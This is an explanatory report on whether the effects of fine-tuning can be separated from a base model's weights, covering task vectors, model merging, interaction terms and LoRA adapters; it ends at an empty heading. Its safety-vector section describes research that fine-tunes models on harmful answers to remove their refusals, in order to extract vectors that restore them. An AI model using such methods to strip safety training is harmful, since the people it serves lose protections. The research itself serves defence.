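# Can the effects of fine-tuning be separated from the base model?

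## What would it mean to separate a fine-tune from its base model?

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to transform its input. Developers set these weights in stages. In pre-training, an algorithm starts from random weights and adjusts them little by little until the network predicts a very large body of text well. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) puts the size of that text at up to tens of trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data or rewards. Post-training is all training after pre-training. It includes instruction tuning on examples of requests and good answers, preference training on judgements about which answer is better, and reinforcement learning,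 which makes rewarded outputs more likely.

The base model is the model that a fine-tune starts from. It may be only pre-trained, or it may already have been fine-tuned to follow instructions, as when a company adapts a chat model that another company released.

*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (Hassid, Adi and Schwartz, 2026) traces the growth of post-training data from millions of tokens in early instruction-tuned models to hundreds of billions, as much text as was used to pre-train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Training on that much text could teach a model a good deal, so it is no longer safe to assume that a model's abilities all come from the base model and that fine-tuning changes only its style.

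Several parties have reason to separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of the base model. A developer who finds a fault needs to know which training stage to repeat. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an auditor asking whether a harmful racial bias emerged during pre-training or fine-tuning. Courts may have to apportion responsibility for harm between the company that trained the base model and the one that fine-tuned it. A licensor whose terms cover the base model will want to know how much of that model survives in a product built on it.

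### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, which works on each token separately. Each part adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it, so for a whole layer, new vector = old vector + layer output. This running vector is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far.

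Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing a particular input. Unlike the weights, they change from prompt to prompt. The residual stream at a given layer is one set of activations, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the activations. Some directions correspond, at least roughly, to a concept or behaviour. Steering means adding a multiple of such a direction to the residual stream while the model runs. This can bring out or suppress a behaviour without changing the weights (*CircuitSteer*, 2026).

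A sparse autoencoder is a separate, shallow network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features from a very long list. Each feature has its own direction and a number for how strongly it is active on a given token (*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, 2026). People can interpret many of these features. However, the list may be incomplete, as *Steering LLMs?* (2026) cautions in its definition, so it could miss a change that fine-tuning makes.

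### What subtraction gives

Fine-tuning normally leaves the architecture unchanged, so each weight in the fine-tuned model has a counterpart in the base model. Subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights gives the weight difference, or task vector. Adding it back to the base weights restores the fine-tuned model, apart from rounding.

This does not settle how much of the behaviour comes from the base model and how much from fine-tuning, because a network's output is not a sum over its weights. Take a network with only two weights, which multiplies its input by the first and then by the second. If the base weights are 2 and 3, an input of 1 gives 6. Fine-tuning raises the weights to 3 and 5, and the output becomes 15. The weight differences are 1 and 2, and a network with only those weights would output 2. The two parts separately give 6 and 2, which leaves 7 of the 15 unaccounted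 for. The 7 comes from products of an old weight and a change (2 × 2 and 1 × 3), so the arithmetic does not assign it to either the base model or fine-tuning. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) works through a similar toy case and notes that non-linear functions between layers have the same kind of effect as products.

The expansion carries over to a layer in a real model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, consider a layer with base weights W₀ and original input x₀. Training changes the weights by ΔW, and because it changes earlier layers as well, the input shifts by Δx. The new output is

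(W₀ + ΔW)(x₀ + Δx) = W₀x₀ + ΔWx₀ + W₀Δx + ΔWΔx.

In a representative layer of a model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, they found that the last term was negligible, meaning that changes in different layers hardly compounded one another. But W₀Δx, the old weights acting on the change in input, made up most of the change in output, and it also depends on both the base model and the fine-tuning.

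The final value of the residual stream can always be written as a sum of layer outputs, but this is of limited help in separating a fine-tune from its base model. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that adding a vector at one layer changes the input to every later layer. Those layers apply non-linear functions to their changed inputs, so the terms they contribute to the sum change too.

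The effects of small weight changes are easier to predict. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, by moving the weights of one layer in steps of increasing size. A linear forecast closely predicted the change in output up to a step size of 0.01 but was inaccurate for very large steps. For whole training runs, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues prove in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) that a penalty on moving away from the base weights can keep the fine-tuned model close to the base model's output plus a linear correction. Without this penalty, as in ordinary fine-tuning, their bound on how far the weights drift grows with training time. Even where the approximation holds, the correction is the weight difference multiplied by the base model's gradient (the sensitivity of its output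 to each weight), so the same difference on another base would give a different correction.

### Four senses of separation

"Separable" can mean at least four things here, and evidence for one of them does not automatically carry over to the rest.

Separating a fine-tune in weights means being able to remove the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights, or move it to another model. Removing the whole difference restores the base model by definition, so that result is uninformative. The informative tests subtract the difference due to one of several fine-tunes, or add a difference to another model, and then measure whether the behaviour in question disappears or appears while other behaviour stays the same.

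Separation in behaviour means that effects add up, so the fine-tuning improves a score by the same amount whatever it is combined with. A factorial experiment tests this by training models with different combinations of ingredients. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) switched five ingredients on and off in small language models and found that the large gains mostly added up. The largest average departure from additivity for any pair was 0.0122 nats, a unit of prediction error, when the best configuration had an error of about 3.68. That was below the experiment's practical bound of 0.02 nats. However, switching on one ingredient could still change the benefit of another by about 0.024 nats, which is enough to matter when comparing modest refinements. The interaction between a base model and a fine-tune may be larger.

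Separation in mechanism means that different internal parts of the model produce the new behaviour and the old ones. Showing it requires finding parts (layers, directions or features) whose removal eliminates the new behaviour and leaves the old ones intact. Each layer's output can also be split exactly into two components, but this does not by itself show that the mechanisms are separate. Nuti and colleagues run the base and fine-tuned versions of each layer on the same residual stream. They call the base layer's output the pre-training component and the difference between the two outputs the fine-tuning component, so the two components sum exactly to the fine-tuned layer's output. But the residual stream already includes the fine-tuning components of earlier layers, so from the second layer on, the pre-training component is the base layer's response to an input that the base model would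 generally not have produced on its own.

Separation in cause concerns what the model would do if a training stage had not happened. Zhang and colleagues define the effect of a stage as the finished model's performance minus the performance of a counterfactual model, one that went through the same training except for the steps in that stage. The direct test is to retrain without the stage. For a fine-tune that came last, no retraining is needed, because the base model is the counterfactual model. To test the effect of pre-training, somebody has to run the whole fine-tuning from random weights. That requires the fine-tuning data, which the maker of the base model may never have seen.

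Strict counterfactuals about pre-training take even more compute. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) measured what a single 194-token passage did to a model by inserting it at step 200 of 9,536 and comparing the outcome with a second full run that was bit-for-bit identical up to that step. Zhang and colleagues avoid retraining by estimating a training stage's effect from records of the original run. The bound on their error grows exponentially with the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training, so late stages are easier to judge than early ones.

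### Four scores

Every causal question can have a definite answer even when the behaviour cannot be divided between the base model and the fine-tune, as an example with invented scores shows. Suppose a test is scored out of 100 and someone has trained all four possible models.

| Starting point | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0 | 5 |
| Base model | 10 | 80 |

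The fine-tune adds 80 − 10 = 70 points to the base model but only 5 − 0 = 5 to the untrained network. Likewise, the base model is worth 75 points if it is counted after the fine-tune and 10 if it is counted before. If the effects simply added up, the finished model would have scored 10 + 5 = 15. The other 80 − 10 − 5 + 0 = 65 points are the interaction, the part of the effect that appears only when the base model and fine-tuning are combined and that belongs to neither alone.

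The skipped-stage test has the same problem with the 65 points. Skipping fine-tuning lowers the model's score by 70 points, and skipping pre-training lowers it by 75. These losses add up to 145 points, although the model only scores 80, because each loss includes the entire 65-point interaction. There are rules for dividing the 65 points between the two stages, but the four scores don't determine which rule to use.

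Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, describes the same difficulty in biology by comparing two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, one can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks does not measure their contributions. Lewontin argues that, for the same reason, one cannot say how much of a person's height is due to genes and how much to environment, although one can say which of two mutually exclusive causes was at work. Asking which stage of training produced a fine-tuned model's behavior assumes that the causes are mutually exclusive, and that assumption fails when the interaction is 65 points out of 80.

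Measured scores can be quite different from the invented ones. Hassid and colleagues fine-tuned purely pre-trained Qwen2.5 models, and copies of them with random weights, on about 3.2 million mathematics questions with answers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model scored 4.2% before fine-tuning and 93.6% after it, while the fine-tuned copy with random weights scored 79.5%. They report no score for an untrained network. If that score is assumed to be zero, which seems reasonable for problems of this kind, the interaction is 9.9 points.

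The base model scored 4.2%, though, largely because of how it formatted its answers. Under looser rules for finding the final answer in its output, the same model scored 61.8%. Using that figure instead changes the interaction from positive to −47.7. A negative interaction means that the two sources overlap. Either can supply much of what the other can, and no score can rise above 100.

Pre-training mattered much more in speech recognition than in mathematics. In *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026), models trained from random weights on 82 hours of recordings ended 60 to 77 points behind their pre-trained counterparts. A better-tuned recipe would have closed some of that gap, but probably not much, since 82 hours is far too little to learn speech from scratch. The mathematics models, by contrast, had trained on roughly 100 billion tokens.

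## Can fine-tunes be added, subtracted and merged as weight differences?

A weight difference is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's, with one number for each weight. Anyone who has both sets of weights can reverse the difference, halve it or add it to another, without training data. If a fine-tune were a self-contained addition to its base model, these operations would have matching effects on the model's behaviour, and adding or removing each fine-tune would show what it contributed.

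Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave these operations the name "task arithmetic". For a task t, such as recognising traffic signs, they write the task vector as

τₜ = θₜ − θ₀,

where θ₀ stands for the base model's weights and θₜ for the weights after fine-tuning on t. An edited model then has the weights

θ_new = θ₀ + λτ_new.

The scaling coefficient λ sets how far to move. With a single task vector, λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model and λ = 0.5 gives a point halfway between it and the base. The other operations differ in how they build τ_new:

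- Addition uses τ_A + τ_B, to make one model that can do both tasks.
- Negation uses −τ_A, to make a model worse at task A.
- Analogy uses τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A), to improve a task D for which there is little data, where A is to B as C is to D.

Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by trying several values on held-out data, so their results are for the strength that worked best, which may not be the full strength of the original fine-tune.

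### The original experiments

Most of the 2022 experiments used CLIP, a purely pre-trained model that learned from captioned images and classifies a picture by comparing it with written labels. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned copies on eight tasks, including recognizing car models, textures, satellite photographs, traffic signs and handwritten digits. When they added the vectors for two tasks, the combined model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two separate fine-tuned models. With all eight vectors, the best combined model kept 91.2%.

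Subtracting a task vector also worked. It cut the largest CLIP model's average accuracy on the target task from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general set of photographs used as a control, only fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same size in each layer left target accuracy at 60.9%, so the effect depended on the vector's direction, not just its size.

For language they used GPT-2 Large, also purely pre-trained. Fine-tuning it on toxic internet comments raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting vector from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%, with little loss of fluency. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments instead lowered it only to 1.8%.

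The original GPT-2 had never received the toxic fine-tune. Subtracting the fine-tuning vector moved the weights away from the base model, in the opposite direction to the fine-tune, and reduced toxicity that came from pre-training. A vector obtained by fine-tuning can evidently change behaviour that the base model already had, so successful negation is not evidence that the behaviour originated in a fine-tune.

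The gains from analogies were smaller. To classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without labelled Yelp data, the team took a vector for classifying Amazon reviews, added a vector for predicting Yelp text and subtracted one for predicting Amazon text. The smallest version of T5, a text model from Google, reached 89.9% accuracy, compared with 88.6% after fine-tuning on Amazon reviews alone and 91.1% after fine-tuning on labelled Yelp reviews. For the largest version they tried, the analogy added only 0.1 percentage points.

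### Why the starting point matters

All these experiments combined fine-tunes of the same base model. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) calls a shared starting point the most important condition for merging. The reason is that the hidden units in a layer can be reordered, along with their connections, without changing the function the network computes. A simple network with L hidden layers of n units each has (n!)ᴸ such arrangements. Two networks that start from different random weights will almost certainly settle into different arrangements, so adding or averaging their weights position by position combines weights with unrelated roles. Fine-tunes of one base model inherit its arrangement, so their weights normally still correspond.

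The weights between the two models also have to work. Consider the straight line from one fine-tuned model to another,

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, with α running from 0 to 1,

and measure the loss (the prediction error that training tries to reduce) at each point. The loss barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the higher of the losses at its two ends. If the barrier is close to zero, the models have linear mode connectivity. Averaging two models means taking the point at α = ½, so a high barrier there means a bad average.

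Song and Zheng show that the loss at this midpoint exceeds the mean loss of the two models by at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L is now a limit on how sharply the slope of the loss can change and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. Doubling the distance quadruples this bound. This fits Ilharco and colleagues' observation that larger learning rates, which move the weights further per step, reduced the accuracy of combined models faster than that of the individual fine-tuned models.

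However, linear mode connectivity only concerns average loss. A merged model could have low loss on ordinary text but no longer show some rare behaviour, such as refusing one kind of dangerous request. Attribution requires a stronger property that relates each vector to particular outputs.

### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, defined that property and named it weight disentanglement. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a model with weights θ on input x, and suppose that each task has its own set of inputs, with no overlap between the sets. The model is weight-disentangled if, after the addition of several scaled vectors,

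- on an input from task t, the output equals f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ), as if only that task's vector were present;
- on an input from none of the tasks, the output equals f(x; θ₀), as if there were no vectors at all.

Under these conditions, task arithmetic adds and subtracts the effects of fine-tunes exactly, and one can tell which fine-tune changed which output. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured departures from this ideal by counting how often a prediction for one task changed when they added the vector for another. For CLIP, such changes were rare close to the base model and became more common once the scaling coefficients exceeded 1.

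The requirement that inputs don't overlap is easy to meet with image classifiers, since no picture is both a handwritten digit and a satellite photograph. It is much harder to meet with a chat model. For example, a medical fine-tune may be meant to answer a question about drug doses that safety training is meant to make the model refuse. The definition does not specify which vector should determine the output for such a prompt.

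CLIP's disentanglement comes from pre-training. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition experiment with networks that all started from the same random weights. The smallest network averaged 48.5% on the eight tasks when fine-tuned on each separately, but the sum of its vectors scored 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3%. A shared starting point is not enough, although learning from scratch probably also moved the weights much further, which would have hurt in any case. So the ability to add fine-tunes as if they were independent parts comes partly from the base model.

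In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of what pre-training provides. They prove that weight disentanglement follows if a model uses separate internal features for separate tasks and its outputs respond linearly to small weight changes. They also acknowledge that complete separation is rare, because tasks often share features. A vector that alters a shared feature for one task will generally alter the outputs for other tasks that use it.

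### When effects add up, and the term that stops them

A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its derivatives there, shows where interference between two fine-tunes comes from. Let g be the gradient of one of the model's outputs at the base weights, meaning its sensitivity to each weight, and let H be the table of second derivatives, which records how changing one weight alters the sensitivity to another. Up to second order,

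f(θ₀ + τ_A + τ_B) ≈ f(θ₀) + g·τ_A + g·τ_B + ½τ_AᵀHτ_A + ½τ_BᵀHτ_B + τ_AᵀHτ_B.

Only the last term, the cross term τ_AᵀHτ_B, involves both fine-tunes, and it makes their joint effect differ from the sum of their separate effects. If both vectors shrink to a tenth of their size, the first-order terms shrink to a tenth and the cross term to a hundredth, which is why the joint effect of small updates is close to the sum of their separate effects.

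The two-weight network from the previous section outputs the product of its weights, 2 × 3 = 6. Suppose fine-tune A raises the first weight from 2 to 3 and fine-tune B raises the second from 3 to 5. A alone gives 9, a gain of 3, and B alone gives 10, a gain of 4. Together they give 15, a gain of 9, which is 2 more than the sum of the separate gains. The extra 2 is the cross term, the product of the two weight changes (1 × 2).

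Even the separate gains of 3 and 4 depend on the base model, because g is the base model's gradient. Two fine-tunes whose effects add exactly on one base can therefore have different effects on another.

Additive effects are not necessarily disentangled. If g·τ_B is large on task A's inputs, B's effect still adds to A's, but it makes A's answers worse. Liu and colleagues show that, in the linear approximation, disentanglement requires g·τ_B to be zero on all of A's inputs. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) turns this condition into a training penalty. During fine-tuning on one task, the method penalises changes that would alter outputs on the others, using a compressed summary of the model's sensitivities in place of the other tasks' data. This improved both addition and negation. The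 penalty has to be applied during training, so it can't help someone examining an existing fine-tune.

It is a separate question whether real fine-tuning stays in the range where the linear terms dominate. For transformers, *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) proves that a fine-tuned model equals the base model plus a linear correction and an error that shrinks roughly with the square root of the model's width. The proof assumes very wide networks and a non-standard scaling inside attention, so it does not guarantee much about any particular commercial model.

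Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested whether linearity fully explains why task arithmetic works in CLIP. They replaced the model with its linear approximation around the base weights and applied the ordinary task vectors to it. With all eight vectors, the smallest model's average accuracy dropped from 71.4% to 57.1%. Ordinary task arithmetic in CLIP therefore also relies on non-linear effects.

They then fine-tuned the linear approximation itself, so the effects of separate fine-tunes added up by construction. Accuracy after adding fine-tunes was up to 5.8 percentage points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. Subtracting a fine-tune lowered accuracy on the unwanted task by up to 13.1 points more, with similar accuracy on the control task. The advantage was smaller for larger models. Developers can apparently make fine-tunes more separable if they plan for it, but few of the fine-tuned models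 now in circulation were trained this way.

There is also some evidence of additivity inside ordinary models. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) examined internal features instead of outputs, in the last five blocks of fine-tuned models. When two task vectors were added at a scale of 0.4, the combined model's features were close to a combination of the features of two models that each had one of the vectors added. Crisostomi (2026) shows in *Model Merging* that a task vector approximates a gradient under standard assumptions, which is another reason addition can work. After a single step of gradient descent, the vector is the gradient of the task's loss times minus the step size, so adding such vectors gives the same step as training on all the tasks at once. Over a longer run, the gradients change as the weights move, and the equivalence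 weakens.

### Averaging, TIES and DARE

Model merging combines several fine-tuned models into one without further training. The simplest method is to average their weights. For n fine-tunes of the same base model, the average is θ₀ + (τ₁ + … + τₙ)/n, so averaging is task addition with λ = 1/n. Averaging has no step to reduce interference between fine-tunes. If one fine-tune raises a weight by 0.04 and another lowers it by 0.04, the changes cancel and the merged model loses the effect of both. Even when changes don't conflict, each fine-tune's change shrinks to 1/n of its size.

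TIES tries to resolve such conflicts. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, describe its three steps:

1. Within each layer, keep only the largest changes of each fine-tune (the top 10% in their tests) and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, determine whether the fine-tunes on balance raise or lower it, and discard the changes that go the other way.
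3. Average what remains and add it to the base weights.

DARE instead drops a random fraction of each fine-tune's weight changes and scales up the rest to compensate, for instance dropping 90% and multiplying the remainder by ten. At that rate, the remaining changes from two fine-tunes overlap at only about 1% of the weights. But averaged over the random draws, the merged weights are the same as with plain addition, which may be why DARE often makes little difference. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) found DARE within 1.2 percentage points of plain addition on each of six CLIP and T5 models.

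Early tests of merging mostly used fine-tunes with clearly distinct tasks. Hitit and colleagues used a mix closer to what people find on public model sites, with twelve public fine-tunes for each of two Llama and two Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They merged random subsets of each model's fine-tunes and scored the results on 16 benchmarks. Plain task arithmetic, which in their set-up effectively averaged the vectors, was the only method with reliable gains. With all twelve fine-tunes, it beat the base model by 1.02 points on average, while TIES gained 0.13 points. Two newer methods that rework the main directions of each weight matrix scored 2.36 and 5.36 points below the base model, and they moved the weights several times further from the base than the other methods did.

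Merging can also fail badly. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) merged sets of eight models fine-tuned from the same base, each on a different language-understanding task, using five methods that included averaging, TIES and DARE. For T5-Large, performance fell by an average of between 26.3 and 34.4, depending on the method, with standard deviations almost as large as the averages. The same method could preserve performance on some tasks while severely damaging it on others. This happened with all five methods, so the failures seem to depend more on which fine-tunes are combined than on the method used.

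### Dividing credit among the parents of a merged model

Merging usually gives each parent model a coefficient, which sets how far the merged weights move along that parent's weight difference. A parent with a coefficient of 0.3 isn't necessarily responsible for 30% of the merged model's behaviour, because a small step along one weight difference may change a behaviour completely while a large step along another leaves it unchanged.

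A fine-tune's own score is also a poor guide to what it contributes to a merge. In tests by Hitit and colleagues, only a quarter of the individual fine-tunes beat their base model, and on average they scored 1.11 points below it. Yet the merge of all twelve beat the base in all four cases. Assigning credit by individual scores would imply that most of the fine-tunes did harm, and would not explain the improvement. One plausible explanation is that the fine-tunes shared some useful changes and averaging shrank their individual defects, but then the benefit comes from combining them.

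One can test what a parent contributes by leaving it out, merging the others again and seeing what changes. This takes much less compute than retraining a model without one of its training stages, because merging requires no training. Ilharco and colleagues evaluated all 256 subsets of their eight task vectors. Twelve parents have 4,096 subsets, which is still feasible if the tests are short. So with merged models, one can often run the counterfactual experiments that are infeasible for pre-training.

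The effect of removing a parent still depends on the merging rule. Under plain averaging, removing one of twelve parents raises the coefficient of each of the others from 1/12 to 1/11, unless one deliberately keeps it fixed. If it rises, the result combines the loss of one parent with the strengthening of the rest. TIES creates a more serious problem because it keeps only the changes whose sign matches that of the total. Suppose three parents change a weight by +3, −2 and −2. The total is −1, so TIES discards the first parent's change and keeps the other two. Without the third parent, the total is +1, so TIES keeps the first parent's change and discards the second's. Because each parent's contribution can depend on which others are present, even the weights of such a merge do not divide into one contribution per parent.

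Where weight disentanglement approximately holds, it is easier to tell which parent caused a fault in the merged model. Suppose the merged model gives bad medical answers, one parent was a medical fine-tune, and the other parents' vectors barely affect medical prompts. Leaving out the medical parent will then identify it as the source among the parents. Comparing merges cannot measure how much the base model contributed, because the base model is present in all 4,096 of them.

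### Safety vectors

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken this behavior even when the new data are harmless. Researchers have therefore looked for a safety vector, a weight difference that represents the safety training and that they could add back after fine-tuning. If such a vector captured safety training and nothing else, safety would be a separable component of the model.

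One way to extract the effect of safety training is to subtract the weights of a purely pre-trained model from those of its safety-trained version. The result also includes the effects of the rest of post-training, such as learning to follow instructions. Another way is to start with a safe model and fine-tune it to be unsafe. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this with two instruction-tuned models that refuse harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuning each for three passes on 500 harmful questions with compliant answers. Subtracting the unsafe model's weights from the original's gives a vector that points from unsafe to safe. This vector takes little compute to make, but strictly speaking it reflects how one harmful fine-tune broke the model's safety, and the original safety training may have changed quite different weights.

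Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned the two models on harmless classification tasks, which removed most of their refusals, and tried to restore them. RESTA, an earlier method, adds the whole safety vector. For their own method, LSSF, they record the model's activations while it refuses 128 harmful requests, find the main directions in those activations, and add only the part of the safety vector that lies along them. The table gives accuracy on the new task and the share of harmful requests from the AdvBench test set that the model refused.

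| Model and new task | Repair | Accuracy | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, news topics | none | 91% | 9% |
| | whole vector (RESTA) | 92% | 99% |
| | filtered vector (LSSF) | 92% | 100% |
| Llama3.1, news topics | none | 86% | 4% |
| | whole vector (RESTA) | 69% | 51% |
| | filtered vector (LSSF) | 85% | 100% |
| Llama3.1, Yahoo questions | none | 63% | 4% |
| | whole vector (RESTA) | 25% | 33% |
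| | filtered vector (LSSF) | 64% | 100% |

Adding the whole vector worked very well on Qwen2.5 with news topics. On Llama3.1, it restored only some of the refusals and lowered accuracy considerably, by 38 points on the Yahoo questions.

The result can also depend on the fine-tune. In *ENCHTABLE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied RESTA to models fine-tuned for programming, mathematics and medicine. The share of unsafe responses fell from 80.2% to 2.0% for programming and from 47.1% to 4.2% for mathematics, but rose from 8.3% to 23.3% for medicine. Their own method follows Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues in fine-tuning a linearised model to obtain the safety vector, then scales the vector to limit conflict with the task. It reduced the medical model's share of unsafe responses to 0.2%.

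In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) concluded that five Llama and Qwen models had no separate safety component, although the successes of the filtered and linearised vectors suggest that something like one remains once the rest is removed. They compared the weights of each pre-trained model with those of its aligned version and computed the directions in which the weights had changed most. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on mathematics problems and, separately, on harmful answers. Keeping only the part of the mathematics update that lay along these directions improved mathematics more than keeping an equally large part along random directions. The same test on the harmful update produced more harm, so the directions made updates more effective whatever their purpose.

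They also mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data and tried to filter out the harm by removing the main directions from the resulting update. Harmfulness fell, but so did accuracy in mathematics. The procedure reduced accuracy more than removing random directions did, and it reduced harmfulness no faster. The harmful update did not especially resemble the alignment difference and overlapped more with the mathematics update.

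These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the two methods used different information. Ponkshe and colleagues derived their directions from the weight difference alone, whereas Zhou and colleagues used activations on harmful prompts, which carry information about how the weights act on those prompts. A change that restores refusals may well exist even if no set of directions is reserved for safety. The evidence that the repair is harmless is also narrow. Accuracy in sorting news articles does not measure whether the repaired model now refuses harmless questions about medicines or explosives, and a vector that simply made the model refuse more often would score well on AdvBench. LSSF looks useful for repairing a model, but it is considerably weaker as evidence that safety training is a separable part of the weights.

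### What a successful subtraction proves

Suppose a model starts giving dangerous advice after two fine-tunes, A and B. An investigator subtracts A's weight difference, and the dangerous advice stops. If subtracting a random vector of the same size doesn't stop it, and the model keeps its other abilities when A's weight difference is removed, the investigator has good evidence that A's weight difference was necessary for the dangerous advice in this particular model.

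The subtraction does not show that A's difference was sufficient, because it may have produced dangerous advice only in combination with something in B or the base model. A test for sufficiency would add A's difference to models without the behaviour, first the base model alone and then others, where the result might differ, and check whether the behaviour appears. Necessity alone is little evidence of which part is responsible, since the two-weight network needs both its base weights and the changes to reach 15. Similarly, the maker of a base model and the party that fine-tuned it could each blame the other by showing that the behaviour disappears when the other's contribution is subtracted.

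If fine-tune A was followed by fine-tune B, subtracting A may also give a different result from skipping A's training. B started from weights that already included A, so subtracting A leaves the base model plus the changes B made on top of A, a combination that no training run produced. Without A, B would have made different changes. The counterfactual effect of A includes that difference, which can only be measured by retraining B from the base model.

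A failed subtraction is even harder to interpret. If A and B were each enough to make the model give the same dangerous advice, removing either one would leave the behaviour in place. An investigator who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was responsible, and would have to remove both at once to discover the overlap.

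## Does a LoRA adapter contain the behaviour it was trained to produce?

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, looks like the clearest case of separation. The developer freezes the base weights, trains a small set of new weights alongside them and saves the new weights in a separate file, called an adapter. The adapter specifies the weight difference between the base model and the fine-tuned model, so nobody has to subtract one from the other to find it. Removing the adapter restores the base model exactly.

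For a base weight matrix W₀ with m rows and n columns, the adapted matrix is

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and α is a setting that scales the result. The rank, r, is much smaller than m and n. Full fine-tuning trains all mn numbers in the matrix, while LoRA trains only r(m + n) (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*). For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million, or 0.4% as many. B starts at zero, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model when training begins.

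A LoRA adapter can be stored in a separate file, but what it computes depends on the base model. When an input x reaches the matrix, the adapter adds (α/r)BAx to the output. Ax is a list of r numbers, each measuring how well x matches one row of A, and B converts them into a change in the output. The base model supplies the activations that make up x. Suppose a rank-1 adapter has A = (1, −1), B = 2 and α/r = 1. If the base model turns a prompt into x = (3, 1), the adapter adds 4. If another base model turns the same prompt into x = (2, 2), the same adapter adds nothing. Any change the adapter makes then passes through later layers, which still contain the base model's original weights.

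### A rank-1 adapter for reasoning

A rank-1 adapter's activity at each matrix is a single number per token, which makes the adapter unusually easy to inspect. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained one for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. They used 1,000 problems with reasoning and answers written by DeepSeek R1, a model that works through problems at length before answering. The adapter covered seven matrices in every layer, 448 in all, and had less than 0.03% as many weights as the base model. The table compares it with a full fine-tune.

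| Test | Base model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The last column gives the adapter's share of the improvement, not of the final score. On MATH-500, the base model could already reach most of the final score. The AIME share is imprecise because the test has only 30 problems. The scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 correct answers, so one more from the adapter would have raised its share by nine points.

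To find out what the 448 components responded to, the team collected the passages where each was most active and had a language model describe what those passages had in common. One component responded to the word "Wait", which R1 often writes before reconsidering a step, another to single-letter variables and exponents, and a third to the numbers in the names of molecules. The components were more likely than ordinary neurons in the base model to respond to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and the connecting phrases of reasoning. Only 22% of the components had one clear meaning, about the same share as for neurons. A sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of all 448 components together produced roughly 2,000 features, of which 62% had one clear meaning, such as "Hmm" as a sign of hesitation or the formula for the volume of a sphere.

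These descriptions show when a component is active, but not how it affects the model's output. The team tried to test those effects by steering with the adapter's directions, but the results were inconclusive. Visible effects required more than 50 times the normal activation, and the model then kept writing "Wait". Removing components was more informative. Without any of its attention components, the adapter still beat the base model. Without its multi-layer perceptron components, it did poorly on all three tests and fell below the base model on one. The attention components could therefore hurt performance on their own, even though they helped when the rest of the adapter was present.

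### Does the adapter hold the skill or switch it on?

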